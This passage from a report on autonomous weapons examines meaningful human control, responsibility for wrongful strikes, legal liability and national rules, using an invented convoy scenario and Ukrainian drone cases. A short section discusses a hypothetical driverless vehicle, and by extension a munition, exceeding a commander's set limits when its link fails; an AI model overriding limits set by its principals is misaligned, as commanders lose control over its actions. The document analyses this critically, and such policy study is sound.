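| Lancet | A ground crew | Probably, while the link worked | Moderate: an operator's account and experts' reading of footage |
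| Shahed types with a Jetson computer | Planners, an operator or possibly software | Only with a working link | Weak: mostly inferred from parts |
| Hornet, Ukraine, 2026 | Unclear | Probably, while the link worked | Weak: antennas show that control was possible, not who used it |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the petrol station and software the object to hit there | No | Strongest of these cases: no antennas and readable code, though mainly from Ukrainian investigators |

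## What would make human control meaningful?

People chose the petrol station as the target for the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but nobody could recall the drone after launch. Whether those people controlled the strike depends on which decisions control requires a person to make, and when. The best-known term for sufficient control is "meaningful human control", but some definitions of it would allow launches that others forbid.

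### From a campaign demand to a disputed standard

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and asked for such control "over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting that demand at the centre of the debate.

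The word "meaningful" rules out token involvement, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, but doesn't define real involvement. Merel Ekelhof's 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. However, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that the definitions have in common: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable weapon, and a system for holding people to account. The Geneva expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

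The hardest part of the standard is the phrase "individual attacks". Wood points out that if a person must approve every strike, the standard also bans defences that shoot down incoming missiles too fast for anyone to approve. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* accepts that approving each attack would secure control, but argues that it gives up the added advantage of autonomy. If one approval can cover a whole operation, though, the phrase limits very little.

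The law doesn't settle this, because people also disagree about what counts as one attack. Wood notes that the legal term can cover a larger combined effort. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a narrower view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon.

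### Twenty munitions and a convoy

Suppose that at 14:00 a commander sends 20 loitering munitions to a square ten kilometres on a side. For two hours they may attack any air-defence vehicle they recognise, without further human approval. The commander wants to clear the way for a helicopter raid at 16:00. Scouts found no civilians in the square that morning.

At 14:40 a convoy of 40 tractors, buses and lorries drives in, carrying families away from shelling elsewhere. A scout drone films the convoy, and the commander orders a recall. Jamming stops the order from reaching eight of the 20 munitions, which keep searching for targets.

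### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on an influential theory from the philosophy of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone outside needs help fails the first requirement, because even a strong reason doesn't change what that person does. The paper treats a weapon and its crew as part of such a process and sets two conditions for controlling it.

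The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If there were children at the target, the system would have to register them and behave differently. A good record isn't enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that told wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a munition that had learned to recognise missile launchers by their camouflage nets might do well on a test range and then attack a haystack covered with a net.

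The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for the results. Suppose the programmers know that the software confuses launchers with lorries, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility but has never heard of the problem. Nobody then meets the condition, even if everyone acted in good faith.

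This theory explains why someone pressing a button may have no real control, while someone far away may have a lot. It also shows that changing where a weapon is used can improve control, as can making the weapon more capable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lane. Keeping munitions away from roads that civilians use would work similarly.

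The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't settle whose reasons count. If the commander wants to spare the families in the convoy, the eight munitions that missed the recall no longer respond to the commander's reasons, but if the commander doesn't care about the families, the munitions are doing what the commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and is clearly guilty. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use, so a weapon can pass their test even if nobody should launch it.

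### Control before launch

Ekelhof looks for human control more in military planning than at the operator's screen. In a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, Ekelhof asks whether even the operators of crewed weapons have as much control as people assume. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. Analysts identified the building, lawyers reviewed the strike and a commander approved it, perhaps days earlier. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof therefore wants any analysis of human control to start from how militaries actually choose targets. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons can lawfully select targets without direct human input in many situations if the military follows a targeting process like NATO's and people decide when and how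 to use the weapon.

The Minab school case supports the emphasis on planning, because the mistake was reportedly in the underlying record. But when many people share control, each may have only a fragment of it. In the convoy example, an analyst vouched for the launchers, a lawyer for the type of target and a planner for the area, but none of them was assigned to watch the road at 14:40. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that official procedures give commanders the understanding they need. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including how well it can comply with the law in that place and whether the enemy could take it over.

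Wood argues that limits set before launch can be enough. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, even though the thermostat can't respond to the fact that a visiting colleague falls ill in the cold. In the same way, a weapon needn't respond to moral reasons if the people launching it have ruled out the situations where that would matter. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites and use it near farmland only at night. Wood also thinks that an officer who sets such limits may decide more than an officer who approves software's recommendations, because setting limits requires thinking through the whole engagement.

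A strike can be controlled in Wood's sense and still have terrible results. Suppose a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, knowing that it could mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and it hits a bulldozer for that reason. Wood still counts the strike as controlled, and compares it to throwing a grenade into a building that may have civilians inside. But a grenade explodes within seconds, while the munitions in the example fly for up to two hours. Wood accepts that users may need to take more precautions as the delay grows. The disagreement is then about how far ahead anyone can reliably judge what a weapon will find.

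### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They took the term from Devitt, who in 2023 proposed giving weapons "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future care. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, commanders would give machines orders in the style of mission command, which many Western armies use for people. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve the purpose within those limits.

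The best reason to give a weapon clear orders in advance is that it can then continue if jamming cuts its link. Another reason is that armies already have rules for holding commanders responsible for what they delegate.

A fictional scenario from Hepworth and colleagues also shows the danger. A driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves.

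For an ambulance, that is probably the right choice. But a munition with the same freedom might relax a limit on civilian risk because the helicopters are due and the commander is out of reach. A human subordinate can also exceed orders, but can understand why the commander set a limit and can be tried for ignoring it. Instructions to armed machines would therefore need to separate preferences that the software may trade against one another, such as speed and concealment, from limits that it may never relax, such as the boundary and the end time.

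### Building the commander's intent into the software

Annett and Giordano work at the US National Defense University but write in their own names. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that approving or vetoing a particular strike comes too late, because software has already positioned forces and ranked targets. They propose Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, in which the commander's intent and limits would shape every automated step.

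Their model borrows from signal processing. $A(f)$ describes a system's behaviour according to how quickly its parts change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to events. A weighting, $W(f)$, strengthens some parts and weakens others, as an equaliser does with bass and treble. The result, $S(f)$, is the system's actual behaviour. When the convoy appears, a suitable weighting would weaken the munitions' quick reactions to possible targets.

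Such limits can work at machine speed and on every munition, including the eight that didn't receive the recall. But someone must first turn "don't endanger refugees" into numbers, and those numbers have no effect unless the munition detects the refugees. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the institute where Annett and Giordano work, acknowledges that such systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent.

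It's also unclear which way the weighting should move. A diagram in the Breaking Defense article shows influence shifting from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. A convoy driving into the target area makes conditions more dynamic, but that is when a commander would want more supervision. An April article by Annett and Giordano had proposed more conventional safeguards: mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. A checkpoint would protect the convoy better, as long as a munition without a link must hold its fire.

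### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. The treaty would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disarm itself.

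The permitted targets are objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The air-defence vehicles in the example would qualify. A farm lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it for military purposes, and a weapon that recognises its shape can't detect when that use ends. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* explains that the limits on duration, area and scale should allow human judgment about a specific attack. Nobody chooses the particular target, so the user has to make sure before activation that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time, would be lawful. That is feasible only if there are few possibilities to consider.

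An outsider can check most of these limits without guessing what a commander was thinking or trusting the weapon to recognise civilians. They are also fairly close to existing practice. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

But a strict rule against using these munitions near civilians could exclude them from most inhabited areas. A commander who still had to destroy the launchers might then use rocket artillery, which the proposed limits don't cover and which could kill more people. The ICRC also gives no figures for how long or how large an operation may be, so two armies could follow very different rules and both say they comply.

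### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | The launch at 14:00 | The eight munitions that missed the recall |
|---|---|---|
| A person controls each attack | Unacceptable, unless all the strikes count as one attack | Not under control |
| Tracking and tracing | Acceptable if the system would respond to civilians and someone properly understands it | Not under control if the commander wants to spare the convoy and they attack anyway |
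| Control through planning | Acceptable if staff properly checked the targets and the area | Under control only if the plan allowed for civilians arriving |
| Wood's limits before launch | Acceptable if the limits suit the weapon's weaknesses | Under control, though perhaps through a negligent decision |
| Human command | Acceptable if the intent and limits were clear | Under command while they stay within both |
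| SYNTHComm | Acceptable if the software contains the intent and limits | Under control if those limits make them hold back |
| ICRC limits | Probably unacceptable, because civilians could drive in and the recall was unreliable | Should have deactivated themselves |

Wood's definition and the tracking theory differ most clearly on the eight munitions, but some of that difference is about words. Under either, people could blame a commander who knew that families were likely to use the road. The practical difference is in what an army has to show to prove that its weapons are under control. On Wood's definition, it is enough to show that a competent person chose the limits. The tracking condition also requires the army to show that the munitions, or the people supervising them, would respond to a convoy.

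The ICRC's verdict on the launch would be the same if no convoy had come. A rule that depends on the outcome can't help a commander decide at 14:00, though the verdict may seem harsh when the mission goes well. The ICRC's limits are the most useful of these proposals for deciding whether to launch. Wood's account adds a way to adapt those limits to the errors a particular weapon tends to make.

### Can control before launch replace a person at the moment of attack?

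A human decision made at launch can provide meaningful control if very little is likely to change before impact. A missile that takes 30 seconds to reach a warship on an empty sea leaves almost no time for a civilian boat to appear. The munitions in the example have two hours, in a place with roads, which gives civilian vehicles time to arrive.

The effect of time, clutter and numbers is easier to see with some invented figures. Suppose that convoys like this one arrive at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within $t$ hours is:

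$$1-e^{-t/10}$$

For two hours, that is about 18%. Suppose also that all 20 munitions are still flying when the convoy arrives, that each passes over all 40 vehicles, and that each attacks the first one it classifies as a launcher. If the software wrongly flags 2% of ordinary vehicles, as in the earlier example, each munition has a chance of $1-0.98^{40}$, or about 55%, of attacking the convoy. On average, 11 of the 20 would attack it.

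The table changes one thing at a time. It assumes that a smaller area receives proportionally fewer convoys, and that a recall arrives before any munition has attacked.

| Mission | Chance that a convoy enters | Munitions that would then attack it, on average | Average wrongful attacks per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 munitions, two hours, 10 km square | 18% | 11 | 2.0 |
| The recall reaches 12 of them | 18% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
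| 5 munitions instead of 20 | 18% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The software wrongly flags 0.2% of vehicles | 18% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 minutes instead of two hours | 2.5% | 11 | 0.3 |
| A 2 km square | 0.8% | 11 | 0.1 |

Shortening the mission to 15 minutes helps about as much as making the software ten times less likely to flag the wrong vehicle, and a commander can do it without a better weapon. More clutter, such as three convoys a day instead of about two, or 60 vehicles instead of 40, would worsen the results in every row.

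If the munitions all made the same mistakes, the averages would be the same, but there would be a 45% chance that none attacks the convoy and a 55% chance that all 20 do. Coordination can make the result even harder to predict. The ICRC argues that users can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities, and that some swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

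A forecast can also fail even when every munition correctly identifies its target. Suppose the army calls off the helicopter raid at 15:00. Destroying a launcher now brings less military advantage, so a strike that would have been proportionate at 14:30 may no longer be, and the munition's camera image would not show the change.

Someone watching at the moment of attack can take such news into account, but only with a working link and enough time. Limits set before launch make that person's job easier by reducing the number of doubtful cases. They are a poor substitute for that person in a two-hour search across a square with open roads.

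### Requirements that someone can check

The accounts disagree about what control is, but they lead to similar demands on a weapon and the people who use it:

| Requirement | For the 20 munitions | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Separate software enforces the boundary, end time, target types and number of strikes | Try to make a munition break each limit, including with false navigation signals |
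| Abort | One order stops every munition that receives it, without a second confirmation | Measure how many stop, and how quickly, under realistic jamming |
| Self-deactivation | Each munition disarms at the end time or after a set period without a link | Cut the link in flight, time the response and see where the munition lands |
| Training | The commander knows what the weapon confuses with a launcher | Have the commander predict the results of test flights, then compare |
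| Testing | Developers measure false alarms among the kinds of tractor, bus and lorry found in the area | Change one detail at a time, such as removing a camouflage net or adding a bus |
| Records | Each munition transmits its limits, software version and detections before impact | Ask an outsider to reconstruct a test strike from the records alone |

How long the munitions can stay armed without a link matters a great deal. A convoy moving at 30 km/h takes 20 minutes to cross the square. If the eight munitions lost their links just as it entered and disarmed ten minutes later, they could still attack it for half of its journey. A two-minute limit would protect it much better, but would make the munitions easier to defeat by jamming.

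Training and testing should also prepare one named person to meet the tracing condition. That person must know how the weapon fails, see new test results after every software update, and accept that others may hold them responsible for launching it.

An army could tick every row in the table for a launch that nobody seriously thought about. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, warns that measures such as audit trails may show control only on paper. Inspectors should therefore also ask how often commanders have cancelled or narrowed a mission because it couldn't meet the requirements. If they never have, the checks may not be affecting decisions, though it's also possible that every plan met the requirements.

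In the example, the commander could narrow the mission by sending the munitions in four groups of five, for 15 minutes each, and having a scout drone check the roads before each launch. On the assumptions above, the average number of wrongful attacks would fall from 2.0 to about 0.3, even without the scout. But the munitions' total flying time would fall to an eighth, and the first explosions would warn the remaining air-defence crews to hide. Some of those crews might then survive to fire at the helicopters.

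## Who is responsible when an autonomous strike hits the wrong people?

Even a commander who sends only five munitions for 15 minutes at a time will occasionally hit a convoy of families. Someone's decision will nearly always have contributed to the strike, but prosecutors usually have to prove what that person knew or intended, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence. Holding the state responsible is easier in principle, though victims seldom have a court that can make it pay compensation.

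### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is to blame, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Operators learn what a complicated machine will do from its manual, which therefore transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to them.

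Matthias argues that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. For example, a Mars rover might remember how easily it crossed different kinds of ground, use those memories to choose its route, and fall into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. Better programming would not remove such accidents, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

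A munition that retrained itself in flight would fit this description, but no weapon known from Ukraine is reported to do so. People retrain the software on the ground, where they can test the new version before launch. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another, and this criticism is an example.

Matthias also considers whether statistics could restore control. The maker of a self-adjusting lift might know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance. Matthias replies that this guarantees nothing about a particular lift, so it can't settle who is responsible. That seems too strict. A driver who runs a red light doesn't know whether a child will step into the road, but is still to blame for taking the chance. A commander who knows that the software wrongly flags 2% of ordinary vehicles and launches over a busy road takes a similar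 chance.

### A machine with its own reasons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so knowingly and without malfunctioning, perhaps because guarding prisoners would require too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers who could be charged when there is no pilot.

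If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. And if the machine learned to make choices that they couldn't predict, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander is a better candidate for blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But if the machine chooses for itself, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, so punishing the commander becomes unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously.

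Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices the commander doesn't control but isn't mature enough to be blamed for them. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family member and why. On this view, it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

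This argument is about machines far more advanced than those in use in 2026. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. Today's munitions recognise more kinds of object, but they don't form their own reasons for attacking a bus. If one hits a bus, the cause is probably an error that somebody could have looked for.

A smaller point in the same article applies much better today. Sparrow notes that a pilot deciding whether to fire may depend on software that has already labelled an aircraft as hostile. If the label is wrong, requiring the pilot's approval doesn't settle who is to blame.

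### Replies to the argument

An officer who can't predict what a weapon will do has a reason not to launch it, so its unpredictability is a poor excuse afterwards. On this view, the officer is responsible for the decision to launch because the officer controlled that decision. This makes Sparrow's objection that blaming the officer is unfair much weaker. The objection still applies if the army hid the test results from the officer, in which case the blame should move to whoever hid them.

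Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that the officer can be held responsible when drones fly through jamming without contact with a pilot, because nobody can check what they detected or targeted. This is a serious obstacle to proving what happened, but a weaker reason not to blame the officer, who can know before launch that nobody will be able to check.

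Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. Armies already divide responsibility among those who write the rules, those who give the orders and those who carry them out, so they don't need to find one person who controlled everything. Working out each share is difficult, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that it gets harder as systems become more complex. If the blame is split among many people, an army might decide that no one's share is large enough to punish.

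Some philosophers suggest that an officer could publicly accept responsibility for autonomous strikes in advance, as a condition of holding the post. Victims' relatives would then at least know who had accepted responsibility. But accepting it doesn't give the officer any more control over the weapon, so the officer may just be a scapegoat.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than artillery, it would be hard to justify rejecting it because no one could be blamed for its mistakes. But there is little evidence so far on whether these weapons do kill fewer civilians.

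A state can also pay for harm even when nobody is guilty. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A government could do the same for wrongful strikes, which would compensate the victims' families but wouldn't tell them why the strike happened.

### What each legal route has to prove

| Route | Who may be liable | What has to be proved | Usual obstacle |
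|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | A prohibited attack, with the required intent or knowledge | The attacker honestly mistook the target |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | The subordinate committed no crime |
| State responsibility | A state | Its forces carried out the strike and broke international law | Few courts can hear the case |
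| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | Disobedience or neglect of duty | The army is investigating itself |
| Claim against a manufacturer | A company | A defect or missing warning caused the harm | Immunities and secrecy |

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. Attackers can meet this standard if they knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events, but generally not if they knew only that deaths might follow. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore expects that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Other courts have required less. For example, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

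Autonomy doesn't always make intent hard to prove. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that, about two years earlier, a swarm of ten drones that chose their own targets killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Soldiers are lawful targets, so this wasn't necessarily a crime. But a commander who launched such a swarm expecting it to kill everyone in the selected area, and knowing that a family lived there, could hardly claim not to have foreseen their deaths.

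Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia, "Who intended those deaths?" A prosecutor might not have to answer that, because deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime. People chose the petrol station, so it would hardly matter that software picked the propane tank. The case could depend on whether those people knew the station was civilian or had reason to think it was fuelling army vehicles.

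Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander who should have known about a subordinate's crimes, which is easier to prove than intent. But the subordinate must be a person, because only people can commit crimes. If a drone hits a bus because its operator honestly mistook the bus for a rocket launcher, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

A state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, but it owes compensation only if they break the law. If soldiers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state may owe nothing. Even when the breach is clear, a state can usually claim immunity in another country's courts, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

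Armies can discipline soldiers for carelessness alone. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures, and found that the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

A claim against a manufacturer can succeed without proof of intent, but the company may be immune. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims about faulty designs, provided the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of those killed in the Vincennes shootdown sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars such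 claims over combat operations. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

The companies that make the parts are even harder to hold liable. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A claimant would probably have to show that the company knew, or ignored clear signs, that its products were going to a weapons maker. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules to make the companies that build autonomous weapons liable.

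### Three mistakes and a bus

Suppose an army's data team accidentally labels 40 photographs of buses with luggage on the roof as rocket launchers while retraining its recognition software. An officer releases the update without the usual test. The next day a swarm of five munitions searches a road. One has a faulty thermal camera, which makes the roof of a passing bus look as hot as a launcher that has just fired. The software labels the bus a launcher, and the other four munitions copy the label.

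A commander has ordered operators to approve or reject every proposed target within ten seconds. An operator sees one blurred image and matching target identifications from five munitions, and approves the strike after eight seconds. Two munitions hit a bus and kill 12 passengers.

Investigators later run the old and new software on images from a working camera and a faulty one. The software proposes a target only if its score is at least 80%:

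| Score for "launcher" | Working camera | Faulty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4% | 30% |
| Updated software | 55% | 91% |

A court could treat both the data team's mistake in its update and the manufacturer's mistake with the camera as causes of the strike. Neither mistake alone would have caused it, but the passengers would have lived if either the team or the manufacturer had done its job properly. The same reasoning applies to the hurried approval if another munition's video clearly showed passengers at the windows.

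The operator honestly thought the bus was a launcher, so a war crimes charge would probably fail. The army could discipline the operator for not opening the second video, but the operator would answer that opening it took 15 seconds and the order allowed ten. If the operator had seen the passengers and approved the strike anyway, the criminal case would be strong.

The commander made a proper check nearly impossible, but didn't order an attack on a bus. Command responsibility doesn't apply because the operator committed no crime, so a prosecutor would need evidence about the commander's own state of mind. If two operators had complained the week before that the time limit had almost led them to approve a strike on a bus, that might show recklessness, which could be enough for some courts but probably not for the ICC. Without such a warning, the order setting a ten-second limit looks more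 like bad leadership than a crime.

On the data team, the soldier who mislabelled the photographs was careless. The officer who skipped the test is more to blame, because the test was meant to catch that kind of carelessness. Matthias's excuse for programmers doesn't apply to either of them, since the software learned its mistake from their photographs and they could have found it before the flight. Soldiers in their position would most likely be disciplined, but military discipline may not apply to contractors.

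If the company that made the recognition software told the army to test every update, it will argue that the army ignored the warning. The faulty camera is harder to excuse, because the American protection for suppliers covers only equipment that meets the approved specifications, and this camera didn't. The bar on claims arising from combat could still defeat the families' case.

The strongest case is against the state. Its forces skipped a test and set a time limit that ruled out proper checks, which suggests they failed to take feasible precautions. The families wouldn't have to prove which officer was most at fault. Investigators could also ask whether the state had reviewed the weapon's legality before fielding it, and whether that review covered later updates. But the state might argue that slower checks weren't feasible in battle, or deny that the munitions were its own.

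Several people in this example did something wrong, so this isn't the responsibility gap that Matthias described. But none of their mistakes is clearly a crime, and the families may have no court in which to sue the state.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, even though the operator had only limited control.

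Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But no instrument directly showed the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and gave a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. A presidential commission found these wider problems, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

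Elish also describes an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided the following year that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator in the bus example could easily become a crumple zone. The approval log shows the operator's name and that the approval took eight seconds, while the faulty labels are hard to find among thousands of photographs on another unit's server. An official report could accurately state that the operator approved the strike without checking the second video, yet badly mislead readers about who caused it.

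A rule that a person must approve every strike can make misplaced blame more likely. If that person has too little time or information to refuse, the rule gives the army someone to blame without protecting the people who might be wrongly hit. Operators can still be at fault, and Elish accepts that those at Three Mile Island made real mistakes. A fair investigation would compare the blame each person receives with how much they could have done to change the outcome.

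Blaming the machine is a mistake. A headline about AI killing three people in Zaporizhzhia can draw attention away from whoever sent a drone to a petrol station in a city.

### What investigators need, and how it disappears

| Record | What it would settle in the bus example |
|---|---|
| Software version, training photographs and test results | Whether the update caused the wrong label and who released it |
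| Original images and camera checks | Whether the camera was faulty and whether passengers were visible |
| Messages that each munition sent and received | Whether five munitions recognised a launcher or four copied the first |
| Orders and mission limits | Who set the ten-second limit and who objected |
| The approval log, with a copy of the screen | What the operator could have known after eight seconds |

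When the two munitions hit the bus, they destroyed any data they had stored, and if they were being jammed, they may not have transmitted anything first. Other drones of the same type can provide some of the missing information, as the unexploded ones did in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza reports that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack. But such finds can't show what an exploded drone's sensors detected in its last seconds.

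Armies could keep much better records. Before launch, they can store the exact software version, the orders and the test results on the ground, safe from jamming and the explosion. During the flight, small messages are most likely to get through. Over a weak link that carries 10 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send, while a 200-byte note of the label, score, position and time takes about a sixth of a second. The munition could send the note first, then the picture if the link lasts.

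A swarm can leave more evidence than a single munition, because the munitions that survive can keep copies of what the others sent. In the bus example, three munitions didn't attack. If the army can recover them, their logs should show that the launcher label came from one camera.

The army that launched the weapon usually controls these records and may prefer not to have them. To counter this, a court or claims body could presume that any required record the army can't produce would have hurt the army's case, unless the army shows that keeping the record was impossible.

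### Prosecutions and compensation in 2025 and 2026

No conviction or compensation award appears to have been made public by early December 2026 for a strike in which software chose the target. Ukrainian prosecutors may be investigating the Zaporizhzhia attack without having said so publicly. The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school as of late October.

Past convictions over strikes with ordinary weapons show what evidence works. In June 2025 a court found Stepan Suminin, a corporal in a Russian military intelligence brigade, guilty of attacking two civilians with a quadcopter that carried a munition. According to IWPR, a journalism organisation, he was the first Russian drone operator convicted of war crimes in Ukraine's Kherson region. IWPR reports that prosecutors proved the attack was deliberate using a photograph of the drone that he had sent to acquaintances and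 messages in which he confessed to his brother and his commander. Someone who launched a munition that found its own target might send the same photograph without knowing what the munition had hit. Prosecutors would then need messages about what that person expected the software to do.

A case about shelling may be a closer precedent. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine reports that a court sentenced a Russian lieutenant colonel in absentia to life in prison after units under his command fired rockets and shells into densely populated parts of Kherson, killing 13 civilians and injuring 60. The court convicted him of war crimes combined with premeditated murder, although a rocket fired into a city isn't aimed at a particular person. Prosecutors could make a similar argument about autonomous drones sent into a city in waves, especially if earlier flights had already hit homes.

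Russia has also tried Ukrainian drone commanders. In July 2026 the state broadcaster RT reported that the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment had been sentenced in absentia to life in prison on a terrorism charge. Either country can convict an absent enemy officer much more easily than it can imprison one.

Compensation awards have the same problem. Slidstvo.Info reports that a Kyiv court ordered Russia and a soldier who murdered a prisoner of war to pay the prisoner's son 50 million hryvnias, about $1.2 million. Russia is unlikely to pay voluntarily. Since 2024, an international register in The Hague has collected claims for damage Russia caused in Ukraine, but it can't pay anyone. The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia could file a claim there without having to show whether a person or software chose the propane tank.

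## What do national rules require?

The officer in the bus example skipped a test that the army normally ran on every software update. Whether an army must run such a test, and who may waive it, depends mostly on its country's rules. The United States has published the most detailed ones. They require developers to test weapons with autonomous functions and senior officials to approve some of those weapons twice, but they don't require a person to approve each strike.

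### Directive 3000.09

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers manually, so it doesn't cover a basic FPV drone.

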